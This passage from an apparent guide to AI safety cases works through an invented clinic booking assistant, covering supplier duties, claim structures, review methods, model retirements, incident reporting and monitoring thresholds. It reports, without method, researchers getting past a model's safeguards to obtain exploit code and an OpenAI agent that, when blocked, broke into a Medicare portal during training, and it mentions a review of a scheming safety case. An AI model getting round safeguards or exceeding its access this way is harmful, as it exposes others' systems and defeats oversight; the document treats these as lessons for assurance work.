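| Both models read an understated symptom as mild | Integrator | Clinics, by rereading a sample | Clinics, to the integrator; nobody tells the providers | Integrator |
| An attacker tampers with the gateway library | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator, to the clinics and the maintainers | Integrator |
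| A clinic enters a diagnosis late | Clinic | Nobody | Clinic, to the integrator | Clinic |
| Host H fails and all 200 clinics lose the assistant | Nobody | Integrator | Integrator, to the clinics | Each clinic, for its extra staff |

The integrator pays first in five of the seven rows, though it can't prevent all the causes alone. This is a reasonable starting point because the patient can identify the integrator, and the integrator chose the suppliers. It also gives the integrator good reason to fill the gaps, starting with the least expensive.

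Supplier M should reject messages over the limit with a visible error instead of cutting them off, and the integrator should compare each message's length before and after it passes through the connector. Either measure would have protected the patient who lost feeling between his legs. The integrator should ask for both, since each takes little work and supplier M could remove its error check in a later update.

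Provider B doesn't have to notify the integrator of changes to model B, because the integrator's contract is with the reseller. The integrator can ask the reseller to promise either to keep the version fixed or to pass on every notice within a day. If the reseller can't get that promise from provider B, the integrator should buy model B directly or choose another checker. Until then, the integrator has to detect changes itself and give a named engineer time to do it.

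Checking for the late diagnosis requires the 20-record sample that the integrator planned when it mapped its dependencies. Clinic staff could draw the sample, but they would be checking their own work, so the integrator should choose which records they examine and should compare the results between clinics.

No contract requires anyone to tell the providers when their models misclassify urgent requests, although the providers need such reports to find patterns across their customers. The integrator could match each patient's outcome with the model version that sorted the request, remove identifying details and send the case to both providers. This would take perhaps an hour a month. Legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents are a separate matter.

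No contract can fill the last gap, because the gap concerns the clinics as a group. The integrator can warn them that waits will exceed two hours by the third hour of an outage and reserve capacity with a second host, but it has no authority over their telephone lines or the regional team of receptionists. The health authority controls both, so the integrator should give it the dependency map and the outage calculation before the 200 clinics go live.

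## Putting the safety case together and judging it

The integrator now has test results, supplier documents, an estimate of joint failure and a table of duties. A health authority that has to approve the booking assistant can't decide from these alone, because each one covers only part of what happens to a patient's request. The safety case connects them, and writing it often reveals that results which looked good separately don't support the claim. (All details about the assistant are invented, as before.)

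### The top claim and the six claims below it

The integrator's top claim is that no more than 1 in 10,000 urgent written requests will go more than two hours without either getting a same-day appointment or being treated as urgent by a member of staff. The claim applies for 12 months, during opening hours at these 200 clinics, with the versions the integrator tested. It also covers urgent requests that the models sort correctly but the software then books too late, which an earlier draft left out.

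| Claim | Evidence | Owner | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models: given the full history, each model misses at most 1 urgent request in 100 | A test on 20,000 urgent requests that clinicians had labelled | Integrator's head of testing | Unless provider B has changed model B since the test |
| Tools: each request reaches the models complete and with its history, or goes to staff | Connector logs, message-length checks, a disconnection drill | Integrator's operations manager | Unless a clinic enters a diagnosis late |
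| Interaction: an urgent label always leads to a same-day appointment or an alert | Hazard analysis of each link, tests of all 32 configurations, the shadow trial | Integrator's chief engineer | Unless a clinic renames its appointment slots |
| Joint failure: both models miss the same urgent request at most 7 times in 10,000 | The same 20,000 requests, sent to both models through the live connectors | Integrator's statistician | Unless patients now write differently from those in the test |
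| Human fallback: staff deal with every request passed to them within two hours | Timed drills on busy mornings | Each clinic's manager | Unless the models stop and every request goes to one receptionist |
| Responsibility: a named person has the time and authority to maintain each safeguard | Contracts, and a conversation with each person named | Integrator's chief executive | Unless that person leaves and nobody takes over |

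The integrator also has to explain why these six claims are enough. *Assurance 2.0* uses a side claim for this, which states what must be true for a step in the argument to work. Here, the side claim would be that an urgent request can go wrong only before it reaches the models, while they sort it, or afterwards. The hazard analysis supports this side claim. If somebody finds another way for a request to go wrong, such as a form that won't open on old phones, the top claim could be false even though all six claims below it are true.

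### What the results add up to

In the paired test, both models missed the same 22 of the 20,000 urgent requests, or 11 in 10,000, mostly from causes common to both. Suppose 15 of those 22 had a blank history. The integrator arranges for staff to look up any missing history and put the request back through the models. In a repeat of the test, the models jointly miss 7 requests, or 3.5 in 10,000. With so few misses, the true rate could be as high as 6.6 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, which is above the top claim's limit of 1 in 10,000.

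The clinics don't have enough staff to close the gap by rereading every request the models file as routine. Each clinic has about 950 of these a day, which would take nearly 16 hours to read at one a minute, and it has one receptionist free for ten hours. The integrator therefore proposes a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 urgent requests. Joint misses account for 6.6 in 10,000, which leaves 3.4 in 10,000 for all failures after sorting. By the rule of three, the integrator needs about 8,800 urgent requests without such a failure to support that figure.

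Each of the two limits carries a 5 per cent doubt. *Assurance 2.0* allows an assessor to treat the doubt in a claim as at most the sum of the doubts in its parts, so confidence in both limits together is at least 90 per cent. Multiplying the two confidences would give a slightly higher figure, but this is valid only if the results are independent.

A reviewer should be suspicious of a looser limit, because any system can pass if the limit is loose enough. The health authority should decide whether to accept the change, and it should first ask how often receptionists miss urgent requests without the assistant. If they miss 1 in 100, the assistant could prevent nine in ten of those delays, but if they miss 1 in 5,000, it could make delays five times as common. Nobody has measured this rate, and such gaps are common. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee,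 Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that claims of being "no worse than" something else often rest on a comparison system whose safety nobody has established.

One day without cloud host H would push the year's rate of delays above even the looser limit of 10 per 10,000 urgent requests. By the earlier stress calculation, patients who write after the third hour wait too long. This would delay 35 urgent patients at each of the 190 clinics without extra help, or 6,650 in total. With 2.5 million urgent requests over 250 working days, that day alone would add about 27 delays per 10,000 to the year's rate. The integrator should therefore make a separate claim about outages, supported by a plan that works without the models. The authority should approve the assistant only if both claims hold.

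### Suppliers' cases as modules

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which arrows join boxes for claims and evidence. They can divide a large case into modules. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering with safety cases, describes a two-component system whose case has one module for each component and a contract module that binds them.

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) adds a module for the whole system. This module contains the argument that the components' contracts fit together, so suppliers don't have to repeat it in their own modules. The paper also distinguishes a GSN contract, which links two arguments in the safety case, from an assume-guarantee contract between components. A GSN contract could link the arguments for the records connector and model A even though the connector's blank histories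 violate model A's assumptions.

Assumptions link the modules. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of a manufacturer that buys a component to report whether a worker is in a certain area. The manufacturer's case assumes that the report is right, and the supplier's case has to support that assumption. The supplier's case in turn assumes that the manufacturer will meet the component's conditions of use. The integrator therefore lists every condition of use in every supplier's module, along with the claim that meets it.

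Suppose provider B supplies a module for model B with three conditions.

| Condition in provider B's module | Claim that meets it |
|---|---|
| Requests are in English | A filter sends all other requests to staff |
| The patient's history is attached | Staff look up any history that the connector fails to deliver |
| The patient is an adult | None |

Provider B has tested model B only on requests about adults, so the model's guarantee doesn't cover the clinics' requests about children, which are about 15 per cent of the total. The model may sort these requests well, but the tests on adults don't show that it does, because a feverish baby needs different treatment from a feverish adult.

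The integrator could add a control that sends every request about a child to a receptionist, who could handle them in about two and a half hours a day. But if children also account for 15 per cent of urgent requests, and she misses 1 in 100 of theirs, her misses alone would come to 15 in every 10,000 urgent requests, more than the top claim allows. The control would need a nurse, or a rule that every child gets a call the same day.

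Restricting the assistant to adults would be simpler. Parents would go back to telephoning, and the top claim would no longer cover children. The safety case would improve at once, although children would be no safer than before the clinics bought the assistant. The health authority should check that the telephone line can take 150 more calls a day at each clinic.

Both repairs depend on recognising which requests concern a child. A mother who writes about her baby from her own account will appear in the records as a 34-year-old woman. The form could ask whom the request is about, and the integrator could test how often parents answer correctly. If parents often answer wrongly, the authority should withhold approval until somebody has tested model B on requests about children. Otherwise, the best choice seems to be to start with adults and run a shadow trial to collect evidence on children.

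Once the integrator has matched the conditions between some modules, it can treat them as one. Ciliberto and colleagues use the same approach in their mathematical treatment of AI agents. Once two inner modules have been checked against each other, the pair's guarantees take the same form as any single module's. The integrator could combine the records connector and the staff's manual lookup into one "history" module. A clinic could likewise use the assistant's whole case as a module in its own case, if the clinic meets the integrator's conditions.

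### Three published structures

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument by Habli and colleagues at the University of York arranges a safety case in layers. The top layer is an ethical argument about how benefits and risks are distributed among different people. Below it is an argument about the system in its setting, and below that are arguments about the models. General-purpose models and models built for one task have separate modules, which can be linked when a developer builds a task-specific model on a general-purpose one.

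This gives a rented model a definite place in the safety case and makes the supply chain part of a transparency argument. The ethical layer also requires that no group bears risk without benefit. This could matter for patients who play down their symptoms, since the assistant might speed up everyone else's appointments by delaying theirs. But the paper concentrates on structure, so the integrator would still have to get the evidence for the general-purpose model module from the provider. The template for that module adapts work by Clymer and colleagues, and Habli and colleagues caution that such arguments are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny.

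Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates and a classification of claims, arguments and evidence. Several of their claim types suit connected tools, such as the tool-limited claim, that the system can call only approved tools, and the access-limited claim, that it can't reach certain data or networks. Lee and colleagues also separate limits enforced by the surrounding software from limits inside the model, such as trained refusals. An integrator can test the software-enforced limits itself but depends largely on the provider for those inside the model.

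They also recognise that an outside company may update a model in ways the system owner cannot control. Each template must therefore state which changes require a new check, any threshold or comparison, and the quality criteria for the evidence. Filling in these fields would have shown that the figure for receptionists was missing. Somebody still has to choose and defend any threshold the template requires.

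*Assurance 2.0* is stricter about each step of reasoning. It allows five kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing it with an equivalent one, and asks that the claims below a step guarantee the claim above it wherever possible. A supplier's condition of use fits naturally as a side claim. The method also asks whether evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this, for evidence e and claim c, is

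(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose a safe assistant has a 95 per cent chance of passing a test that supplies every patient's history. An unsafe one might have a 90 per cent chance, because the test avoids its main weakness. The measure is then only about 0.03. If the test uses the live connector and an unsafe assistant has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the measure is 0.81.

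Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed the method, mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities. A rough "high" or "low" is usually enough to expose a useless test. Their framework sets no threshold for how much remaining doubt is acceptable, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that practitioners have to set one themselves.

An integrator could combine the three by taking the layout of its safety case from York, checking each step by the rules of *Assurance 2.0*, and using the templates to make sure that every claim has a threshold and a trigger for rechecking.

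### How a reviewer works through the case

In their external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of the case's writers. They recommend that reviewers form their own view of the risks and the weakest claims before reading the developer's view. One round of review took about four person-months. They add that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. A reviewer of the booking assistant should therefore begin with the quickest checks.

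The reviewer can check the scope in an hour by comparing the top claim with the decision and with what patients will do. The claim covers only opening hours, so a request sent at eleven on Friday night can wait until Monday without counting as late. Either the form has to tell patients this before they write, or the claim has to cover requests sent outside opening hours.

To find claims that depend on a single supplier's statements, the reviewer sets those statements aside and checks which claims still have support. The claim about tools is still supported without supplier R's statements, because the integrator has its own logs. But the claims about the models and joint failure both depend on provider B's assurance that model B hasn't changed. The integrator needs its own check, such as sending model B a fixed set of requests every night.

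Evidence counted twice is harder to spot because it often appears under two names. The claims about the models and about joint failure use the same 20,000 requests. This is legitimate, but a mistake in the clinicians' labels would damage both claims, so they don't provide two independent reasons for confidence. Barrett and colleagues found similar overlap among Google DeepMind's tests of stealth, which were less independent than one would expect from their number.

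Next, the reviewer marks every place where the integrator has multiplied probabilities or described safeguards as layers, and asks what could make both factors or both layers fail at once. The team in the RobotCorp trial left a serious defeater of this kind unresolved, the possibility that its four main safeguards shared a failure mode. For the booking assistant, the reviewer should ask for the paired test and reject an estimate made by multiplying two separate miss rates.

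A reviewer can't find missing hazards just by reading the safety case. One method is to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. *Assurance 2.0* suggests having a different team write it, and that team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. At the clinics, that team might start with the morning after a public holiday, when four days of requests arrive at once and the fallback staff have the least time.

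Finally, the reviewer reads the open defeaters. If a doubt is serious and nobody can reduce it, the case has failed. If somebody has accepted a doubt, the reviewer looks for that person's name, an estimate of the doubt's size and the reason for accepting it. British practice offers a standard for judging that reason, which is that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. The owner may stop reducing a risk when going further would cost grossly more than it is worth, but not because time ran out before the launch.

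### What a weak case looks like

Suppose the integrator had submitted this summary instead: "The assistant is safe for clinical use. Both models score above 95 per cent on medical examinations. All suppliers hold current certificates. We have resolved 46 of 48 defeaters."

The claim has no setting, period or limit, so no result could contradict it. The examination scores are for questions with complete information. The certificates show only that suppliers met their own specifications, as the records connector did.

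The count of defeaters sounds the most rigorous but may be the most misleading part. Some engineers express confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The 46 resolved defeaters could be spelling errors in the user manual, while the two unresolved ones could be the blank history and the missing night-time staff. A team can also improve its score by adding trivial defeaters and resolving them.

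Real safety cases have subtler faults. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on particular tasks, but the argument depended on the broader claim about deployment. At most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed linked their claims to monitoring and governance after release.

### Confirmation bias, paperwork and the dispute over frontier AI

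Critics of safety cases object that a company that has already decided to sell a product will write whatever argument permits the sale. The countercase and the search for defeaters help against this only if the people who use them are allowed to delay the product. External reviewers usually arrive late, when a delay is most expensive.

A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger, as Habli and colleagues note. They answer that safety cases work when they change how an organisation thinks about risk throughout a project. This is plausible but hard to test, because a supporter can always say after an accident that the organisation lacked the right attitude.

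Feakins and colleagues defend the method but object to how researchers use it for frontier AI. Besides the reliance on tests of finished models, they criticise a template that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They also object to a proposal for a separate case at each stage, such as a "pretraining safety case", because this could hide how decisions at one stage affect another. Finally, they ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who sets that threshold.

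Clymer and colleagues deliberately addressed only the decision to deploy and said that others could extend their framework to training, which partly answers the criticism. Adding the missing argument to a template is also fairly easy. The objection to splitting a case is more serious, because an integrator can't see how provider A trained model A and so has to split its case. Yet Habli co-wrote both this objection and the BIG argument, which consists of modules. The two positions are compatible if an integration argument connects the modules. Separate cases for each stage might lack such an argument.

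Feakins and colleagues also answer two critics of safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. Bowen and colleagues argue that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that military safety practice, which Bowen and colleagues cite, requires reassessment until a system is retired.

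The reply to Bowen and colleagues seems right about established practice. The reply to Greenblatt is weaker because it describes what a good safety case should contain, while he worries about how people behave when they have to argue for a conclusion. An integrator could act on his concern by having its testers report their results to the health authority before anyone drafts the argument.

Language models make the paperwork problem worse because they can produce a fluent safety case in minutes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional cases assume the system is fairly stable, the evidence is fairly stable, and people manage the changes, and that AI weakens all three assumptions. AI tools may also select or summarise the evidence, so a reviewer should ask to see some of the raw test records.

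Barrett and colleagues, who ran the RobotCorp trial, propose that the person who approves a system also keep a register of what they don't understand. Each entry records how well the approver understands the item and whether the decision depends on it. The health authority's director doesn't need to know how the gateway library formats messages, because the test result is enough. If she can't explain why the joint miss limit is 6.6 in 10,000 when the test gave 3.5, she should find out before she signs, or state whose judgement she trusts and why. Barrett and colleagues also suggest asking approvers to defend the case without an AI assistant. The idea is promising, but they have only designed such tests and haven't yet tried them on anyone.

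### Who could own a case for the whole ecosystem

The integrator can own the assistant's safety case because it can change the product when a claim proves false. No organisation can change all the assistants, models, gateways and hosts that a country's clinics use. Yet somebody might reasonably want a safety case for a claim about all of them together, such as "no single failure will leave more than 50 clinics unable to recognise urgent requests for over two hours".

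A regulator is best placed to be responsible for the safety case because it can demand information from competitors. Financial regulators already identify suppliers that many banks share. But if the regulator wrote the case, it would be judging its own argument, and it might be slow to admit that a system it had approved was unsafe. It would need an outside reviewer with the right to publish their findings.

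An industry body would know the technology better and could set common conditions of use, so integrators wouldn't have to negotiate each one. But it couldn't compel companies that hadn't joined, and its largest members would often be the shared dependencies that the safety case ought to examine. An insurer would see losses across many customers and could charge more for risky arrangements. It could also protect itself by excluding some events from its policies, as insurers already do with large outages at model providers, but that wouldn't protect the clinics from the outage.

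Lee and colleagues propose dividing the work so that no single party has to write the whole safety case. Developers and system owners build their own cases, government bodies or accredited third parties check them, and a registry stores the approved versions so that oversight organisations can compare systems and trace changes. If each entry named its model versions, hosts and libraries, these organisations could see that 40 separately approved products depended on host H, even if no product's case mentioned the others. The registry would be much less useful if its entries were confidential.

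For now, nobody could honestly take responsibility for a safety case covering the full ecosystem, because nobody has the power to make its claims true. A health authority could take responsibility for a smaller case about the clinics it funds, covering only shared outages and the fallback plans it controls. It could require the dependency list as a condition of approval, rehearse the loss of host H across the region, and record the questions that suppliers refuse to answer as open defeaters.

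## Keeping the assessment valid after release

A health authority that approves the booking assistant for 12 months is approving particular versions of its parts, most of which other companies control. (All details about the assistant are invented.) The RobotCorp team limited its claim to three months, which forces more frequent reviews, but provider A could change a classifier on the second day of either period. The integrator therefore needs both an expiry date and a list of events that end the case early.

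| Change | How the integrator learns of it | What it retests |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider's notice; the model name that comes back with each answer | The model's own misses, the misses it shares with the other model, the format of its labels |
| Altered classifier | Often only from its own nightly test | Requests that mention poisons, overdoses or weapons, and what happens to blocked ones |
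| Edited system prompt | Its own change log | Both models, because both use the instructions |
| Tool update | A changed hash or tool description | The links on either side of the tool, especially how missing data reaches the models |
| New use | A clinic's request, or a shift in what patients write about | The scope first, then every claim |
| Supplier's withdrawal | A contract notice, the news, or an error message | The substitute, with the integrator's own instructions and connectors |

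A new use is easy to overlook because no software changes. If some clinics start telling patients to order repeat prescriptions through the form, the assistant will sort a kind of message that nobody tested it on. The integrator could catch this by counting patients' messages by subject each week.

### Version pinning and retirement

An integrator pins a model by requesting a dated version, such as the GPT-5 of 7 August 2025. The pin lasts only until the provider retires that version. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice for generally available models, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). If provider A gave the same notice in the first of the assistant's 12 months, model A would be retired by the seventh or eighth month. Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models stop working on the same day as their base model.

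After the shutdown date, a request for GPT-5 returns an error. Google instead planned to route requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models automatically from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Rerouting keeps a shopping site online, but an error would be safer for the booking assistant, because its software sends unanswered requests to receptionists, who would notice the problem within minutes. A rerouted request gets a prompt answer from a model that the integrator has never tested.

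Anthropic gives several of its models a "not sooner than" date, the earliest on which it might retire them. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for Claude models, so an integrator that buys through a cloud also needs that cloud's dates. Schedules also differ between a provider's app and its API. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 and generally retires models there once they are two generations old, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

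The recommended replacement may differ in behavior and price. OpenAI charges four times as much for input to GPT-5 mini's successor and 2.5 times as much for output, and the successor lacks one of the old settings for how long the model reasons. For high-volume work such as classification, TecAdmin suggests first trying GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that costs less than GPT-5 mini did. An integrator that followed this advice would still have to measure how many urgent requests the cheaper model misses.

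### Two withdrawals in 2026

A provider can also withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to its age. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor, the AI code editor. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end access on 12 November, 76 days later, the longest notice the contract provided. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them.

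Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). He said OpenAI accounted for about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, and he opened talks. Users could switch to another provider's model inside Cursor, install OpenAI's own coding extension, or connect their own OpenAI account. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) pointed out that connecting an account would not have worked for autocomplete or background agents.

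On 12 November, the day access was due to end, OpenAI extended it without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with stronger protections, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Developers who had already moved could have stayed, but nobody could have known that in October. The booking assistant's integrator should start testing a substitute on the day it receives a cut-off notice. It should also check its contract with provider A for a change-of-ownership clause before it accepts an offer from a larger company.

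Customers of Claude Fable 5 got no notice before Anthropic suspended it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers got around its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

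Access came back in stages. According to Fortune (2026), the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer and were given no date.

An order like this would have left the clinics without model A for 12 full working days, four times as long as the outage in the earlier stress scenario. The receptionists can't read every request for that long, and the inventory still lists no tested substitute for model A, so the integrator should test a third model now.

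### Changed behaviour under the same name

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers the blocked requests instead, and the user receives a notice.

BridgeMind, a group that tests coding models, reran its tests after the return. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and the refactoring score (for reorganising existing code) from 73.6 to 38.4, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. BridgeMind blamed the classifier for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the scores, and they are weak evidence of how well the model sorts patients' messages. But the explanation fits Anthropic's description, and it shows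 how a product can get much worse without any change to the model's weights, even when the version number is pinned.

The integrator can watch for such changes by sending both models the same 500 requests every night. The set should include a few dozen that a classifier might block, such as the farm worker's message about pesticide. Suppose two answers change on an average night because models vary a little from one run to the next. If these changes are independent, an alarm set at eight changes would go off by chance only about once in two and a half years. The software should also record which model answered each request, because a notice that only the software receives won't help unless somebody can read it later.

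### Following a change to the claims that depend on it

Change-impact analysis is a way to decide what to retest. The assessor writes down exactly what changed, then finds every claim whose evidence came from the changed component and every other component that makes an assumption about that component. After retesting those claims, the assessor checks whether the top claim still follows. For each claim not retested, the record should state why the change can't affect it.

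Suppose provider A announces a new version of model A and reports better scores on medical questions.

| Claim in the safety case | How the update could affect it | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The new version may miss different requests | The 20,000 labelled urgent requests |
| Tools | It may accept less text than the old one | The longest patient histories |
| Interaction | It may write "same day" where the software expects "urgent" | The link from the model to the calendar |
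| Joint failure | It may share more misses with model B | The same 20,000 requests through both models |
| Human fallback | It may mark more requests urgent, or refuse more | The number of requests that reach staff |
| Responsibility | No effect, if the same people keep their duties | None |

In the last test, with the missing histories looked up, each model missed 180 of the 20,000 urgent requests, and 7 of these were missed by both. The new version of model A misses 120, a third fewer, but model B also misses 14 of those. The correlation between the two models' errors has risen from about 0.03 to about 0.09.

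The joint miss rate has doubled from 3.5 to 7 in 10,000, and at 95 per cent confidence it could be as high as 10.9. That upper bound exceeds the safety case's limits of 7 for joint misses and 10 for all failures together, so the update fails on both, although model A is better than before. This can happen when the new version fixes mistakes that model B was already catching and adds a few that model B also makes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which suggests this may not be unusual.

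The integrator should keep the old version for as long as provider A offers it and use that time to look for a checker that differs more from the new version. It could also try new instructions for model B. But if it keeps adjusting them until the same 20,000 requests give a good result, that result will show how well the instructions suit those requests more than how well they work for patients. It should therefore set aside several thousand labelled requests that nobody uses until the final check. It also can't reuse model B's old answers, because it doesn't know which version of model B gave them.

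The analysis is only as accurate as the record of dependencies it relies on. Zhang and colleagues found pairs of updates that were safe separately but failed together, so an integrator that plans to install a model update and a connector update in the same week should test them together. It should also rerun all its tests once a year, including those for claims that no recorded change has affected.

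### Reporting incidents in both directions

An integrator and a provider need to share information quickly after an incident, because the integrator learns what happened to patients and the provider learns what happened across its customers. An incident in Australia shows where delays can occur.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during internal training and evaluation. A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked some of its requests. Without an account or password, the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called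 the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI discovered its agent's access to the Medicare portal in mid-August, while reviewing older activity after the attack on Hugging Face. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, with a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. They told the country's cyber security agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives this chronology, and the blog draws on the Guardian's reporting.

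About eight weeks passed before anyone noticed the breach, nearly four more before OpenAI wrote, and 12 days before the agency contacted the company. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted the investigation to examine why the government's own systems had missed it. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

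A first notice needs to cover only what happened, when, which versions and systems it involved, and whom to call. The full account can follow. Each company in the booking assistant's chain should give the others a contact that somebody watches day and night, and test it with an unannounced message twice a year. The integrator also needs a public address for reports from anyone the contracts don't cover, such as Services Australia, which was not the agent's user.

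Legal deadlines for reporting an incident are a minimum requirement. They run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or, in New York, from when it establishes that the incident happened.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with systemic-risk models, to the AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
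| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 at the earliest | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The clinic to the data protection authority; the integrator to the clinic | 72 hours for the clinic; "without undue delay" for the integrator |
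| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |

The Medicare incident probably fell outside all of these rules, because it happened in Australia, injured nobody and exposed no known personal data. Only the data protection rule in the table requires a report along the deployment chain, from the integrator to the clinic. If provider A discovers that its model treats blank histories as healthy ones, it may not have to tell a regulator, and the integrator will hear about the problem only if their contract requires A to report it.

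### Flaws that affect several providers

A flaw in one model often exists in others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared system for reporting such flaws, modelled on software security. Researchers would use a standard report form, and providers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue people who test in good faith. A coordinating body would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

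The Fable 5 affair is a good argument for the last part. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed one company's models from the market over a capability that several competitors' models also had.

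The usual objection to early disclosure is that it gives attackers a method before anyone can block it, and a report sent to 20 companies is more likely to leak than one sent to a single provider. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that could help with disclosure decisions. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. If a technique is already circulating online, secrecy mainly keeps defenders uninformed. If it is powerful and hard to find, the coordinator could first tell only the providers that can block it.

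Integrators rarely need the working attack. A warning that names the affected versions and a temporary precaution would be enough for most of them. Many flaws that matter to the clinics aren't attacks, and publishing that a model misreads blank fields would barely help an attacker. The integrator could publish that finding immediately, but send provider A a private report about a phrase that makes any sore throat look urgent.

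### Monitoring thresholds

The integrator sets these thresholds before release, when nobody is yet under pressure to explain away a bad number.

| Signal | Normal value | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from an untested model version | 0 | 1 | Switch to the tested version or substitute |
| Changed answers in the nightly run of 500 | 2 | 8 | Halt updates and repeat the paired test |
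| Requests without a history | 4% | 8% in an hour | Check the records connector and warn staff about extra lookups |
| Requests marked urgent | 5% | Below 4% or above 7% in a day | Have clinicians read a sample of 200 |
| Longest wait for a request passed to staff | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | Bring in another receptionist |
| Misfiled urgent requests in the pooled weekly sample | 1 | 4 | Reverse the most recent change |

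The range for urgent requests is deliberately wide. With 200,000 requests a day, chance alone would rarely move the urgent share by more than 0.15 percentage points, but a flu outbreak could move it by a whole point. A narrower range would trigger alarms every winter, and staff would learn to ignore them.

### When to switch the assistant off

Switching off has its own victims. By the earlier calculation, one day without the assistant delays 6,650 urgent patients by several hours. Suppose a fault raises the joint miss rate to 50 in 10,000. The assistant then misfiles 50 urgent requests a day, and each of those patients may wait three weeks. To compare the two, somebody has to decide how much worse the long wait is. If the clinicians judge one three-week delay to be as harmful as 20 delays of a few hours, switching off does less harm only when the assistant misfiles more than

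6,650 ÷ 20 ≈ 333 urgent requests a day

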